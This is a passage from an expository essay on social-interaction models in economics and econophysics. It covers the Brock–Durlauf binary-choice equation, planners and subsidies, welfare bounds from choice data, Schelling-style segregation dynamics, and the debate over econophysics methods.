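m = tanh[β(h + 2Jm)]

The planner acts as if the interaction were twice as strong. With no bias, a majority forms without a planner only when the noise level is below J, but the planner would create one whenever it is below 2J. At βJ = 0.8, for example, people divide evenly between the apps without a planner. The planner would put about 95% of them on the same app, raising the average payoff by 0.19J.

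A payment could have the same effect as the planner's orders. If everyone who used A received about 1.78J, financed by an equal tax on all residents, 95% would choose A voluntarily. This payment equals the benefit that one more user of A brings to the others when 95% already use it.

With a quadratic penalty, the planner has much less to correct. Ruth's move shifts the average towards people on A and away from people on B. Their gains and losses cancel exactly at any average choice, so her move has no net effect on the others. The average payoff, apart from a constant, is hm + Jm²/2 + T × S(m), which is free utility. Its derivative is zero where m = tanh[β(h + Jm)], so the planner's choice is one of the equilibria that people could reach by themselves, though the planner could still help them reach the best one.

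### Why choices do not settle welfare

A policy can therefore help people in one version and harm them in the other, even if they make the same choices in both. Suppose that in the evenly divided city with J = 1 and β = 0.8, everyone who uses A gets a reward of 0.20, again financed by an equal tax. Both versions have a single equilibrium, and the share using A rises from 50% to 67%.

In both versions, the reward also leads some people to use an app that suits them less, which lowers the average payoff by 0.071. If matching brings a gain, the larger majority adds 0.111, so the reward raises the average payoff by 0.040 overall. If deviating brings a penalty, the larger majority adds only 0.056, so the reward lowers the average payoff by 0.015 overall. An economist could not tell whether the reward had raised or lowered the average payoff, even with a complete record of people's choices before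 and after it.

*Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2019) showed that this problem arises for a much wider class of policies. Data that are enough to predict how a subsidy changes demand may not be enough to calculate its effect on welfare, even when the equilibrium is unique and the researcher knows the model's exact form. This is because different reasons for following others can produce the same interaction coefficient but affect well-being differently.

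Bhattacharya and colleagues illustrate their methods with experimental data on mosquito nets in rural Kenya. If households are more likely to buy a net when their neighbours have one, they may value a net more when others use them, or they may feel worse about being the only household without one. A subsidy that leads more neighbours to buy nets makes owners better off in the first case and the remaining non-owners worse off in the second. Choices depend only on the difference in value between owning and not owning, so the researchers cannot infer from them which case holds. They instead calculate upper and lower bounds on the welfare effect. These bounds may be close enough to decide on a policy, and otherwise they show how much the effect depends on people's reasons.

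### When individual moves make everyone worse off

*Competition between collective and individual dynamics* (Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues, 2009) works out what self-interested people maximize, if not their total payoff, in a version of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

Their city consists of blocks with the same number of flats, and half of all flats are empty. People like half-full blocks best. In one case, a resident's utility is 1 in a half-full block and falls steadily to 0 as the block empties and to 0.5 as it fills up. Everyone would have a utility of 1 if people spread out evenly. But if they move by logit choice, consider only their own utility and make few errors, about 42% of the blocks end up empty and the rest are about 87% full. Everyone then has a utility of about 0.63.

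Suppose each block has 100 flats, and a few random moves have left one block with 48 residents and another with 52. A resident who moves from the first block to the second raises their own utility from 0.96 to 0.97. The 47 people left behind lose 0.02 each and the 52 residents of the other block lose 0.01 each, for a total loss of 1.46. The emptier block is now less attractive, so more people leave.

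These moves do maximize a potential, which Grauwin and colleagues call a linking function. It is the sum, over all blocks, of the utility each resident would have had on arrival if the block had filled one person at a time. The sum ignores how later arrivals affect earlier ones, so it can be high in a crowded block where nobody is very happy. As Bouchaud emphasizes, the potential and the total utility are different functions whenever people affect one another.

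Grauwin and colleagues then let people give a weight α to their effect on others, from α = 0, where they are selfish, to α = 1, where they care only about total utility. In this city, α = 0.5 is enough to produce the best outcome, although economists usually expect that to require α = 1, for example through a tax equal to the full harm that a move causes. The general threshold is 1/(3 − 2v), where v is the utility of living in a full block, which is one third when v is 0. But when v is 0.8, average utility does not improve until α reaches 0.2, and the best outcome requires about 0.71.

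These thresholds apply to the long-run distribution, and a city that is already segregated might take an extremely long time to reach it. With v = 0.5, suppose Ruth lives in a block with 87 residents and considers moving to an empty one. Her utility would fall by 0.61, while her 86 neighbours would gain 0.86 in total. At α = 0.6, which is above the threshold, she counts their gain as 0.52, which is less than her own loss, so she stays. If fifty people moved to the empty block together, each would have a utility of 1. This helps explain why Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, found that even a small amount of coordination can break up segregation.

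The same weight can be added to the app game. If matching brings a gain, someone who gives weight α to the others' payoffs behaves as if J were (1 + α) times as large, so the average choice satisfies

m = tanh[β(h + (1 + α)Jm)]

This is Brock and Durlauf's original equation at α = 0 and the planner's at α = 1. At βJ = 0.8 with no bias, a majority forms once α exceeds 0.25, but it reaches the planner's 95% only at α = 1. A partial correction can therefore be fully effective in the segregation model but not in this one. People in the city move too readily because they ignore the harm they do to others, while players in the app game join the majority too seldom because they ignore the benefit to others.

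### The dispute over method

In 2006, the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod published *Worrying Trends in Econophysics*. All four were sympathetic to econophysics, which applies methods from physics to economics, especially to financial markets. But they complained that its researchers did not know the economic literature, resisted rigorous statistics and expected to find universal laws in too many areas. They were also troubled by models that treat trade like collisions between gas molecules and assume that the total amount of money is fixed.

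McCauley (2006), in *Response to Worrying Trends in Econophysics*, replied that he had long made much of this criticism himself, but he disagreed with some of it and with part of the proposed remedy. *Is economics the next physical science*, published in Physics Today, had already conceded that economists were usually better trained in statistics. It defended physicists' search for universal laws as a different goal, one that most social scientists had given up in favour of documenting differences. Ormerod (2016) returned to the subject in *Ten years after “Worrying trends in econophysics”*, crediting econophysics with important discoveries but finding that it still had little influence on economists and policymakers. He saw unfamiliarity with economics and weak statistics as continuing obstacles.

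The complaint about conserved money does not apply to binary-choice models. Nothing in the app game has a fixed total, and the payoffs describe what people want. Grauwin and colleagues keep the number of residents fixed, but that is reasonable for people moving within a city.

The charge that econophysicists ignored economics is partly fair. According to *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* (2021), most of them did not know that Föllmer, Blume, Brock and Durlauf had already used statistical mechanics. In binary choice, this mainly led to duplicated work. For example, stochastic potential and free energy were developed separately. Economists also overlooked some of what physicists knew, including the waiting times found in magnets.

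Weak statistics have been a bigger problem. Gallo and colleagues' estimates for Italy would have indicated strong imitation even if there had been none, and Michard and Bouchaud's result for mobile phones depends on five countries. Economists have had similar trouble too. Bisin and colleagues used a much more careful method to study American schools, but still concluded that most of the schools were at an equilibrium that is normally unstable.

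The search for universal laws has a sound mathematical basis here, since many kinds of noise and taste lead to the same square-root growth of the majority. The prediction is therefore robust, but we can't identify the kind of noise or taste by observing such growth. A government planning a subsidy would also need to know where the threshold is and why people conform, both of which vary from case to case.

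Bouchaud raises a different objection, to the logit rule itself. He finds the usual arguments for it rather weak and suspects that researchers use it mainly because it is convenient and leads to the Gibbs distribution. The basic transition from one equilibrium to several does not depend on the rule, and he notes that people need not share the same precision or desire to conform. With no bias, several equilibria become possible when the average of βJ over the population exceeds 1. The Gibbs distribution, however, requires detailed balance, which Bouchaud considers the exception when people interact. Without detailed balance, populations may circulate among configurations and could sometimes escape a bad equilibrium much sooner.

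The most serious objection came from Durlauf, one of the economists who had introduced these models. Durlauf (2005), in *Complexity and Empirical Economics*, reviewed historical cases, power laws and studies of social interaction, and judged that none of them provided compelling evidence. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to whether other explanations would produce the same data. Durlauf (2012), in *Complexity, economics, and public policy*, still argued that the models can improve standard economic analysis as a complement to existing methods.

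Durlauf's main historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David had argued that early accidents made it the standard although the Dvorak layout was better, while Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed that Dvorak was better. Durlauf thought that settling this would not be enough, since people today might keep QWERTY over a clearly superior new keyboard just to avoid the effort of learning it. He also suggested that some supposedly permanent cases of lock-in may only be very long-lasting, which is what the Ising game predicts for any finite population with noise.

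The point about effort also applies to hysteresis, which otherwise seems to be the most distinctive prediction of the Curie–Weiss equation. If cigarettes become expensive and then cheap again, and fewer people smoke than before, they may be imitating one another. But those who quit may also have lost the habit, and would then stay off cigarettes whatever the others did. To distinguish imitation from lost habit, researchers could raise the price for only a few people in each school and see whether they go back to smoking when it falls. People who had lost the habit would not, whereas people who imitate others would rejoin the majority, whose behaviour had never changed.
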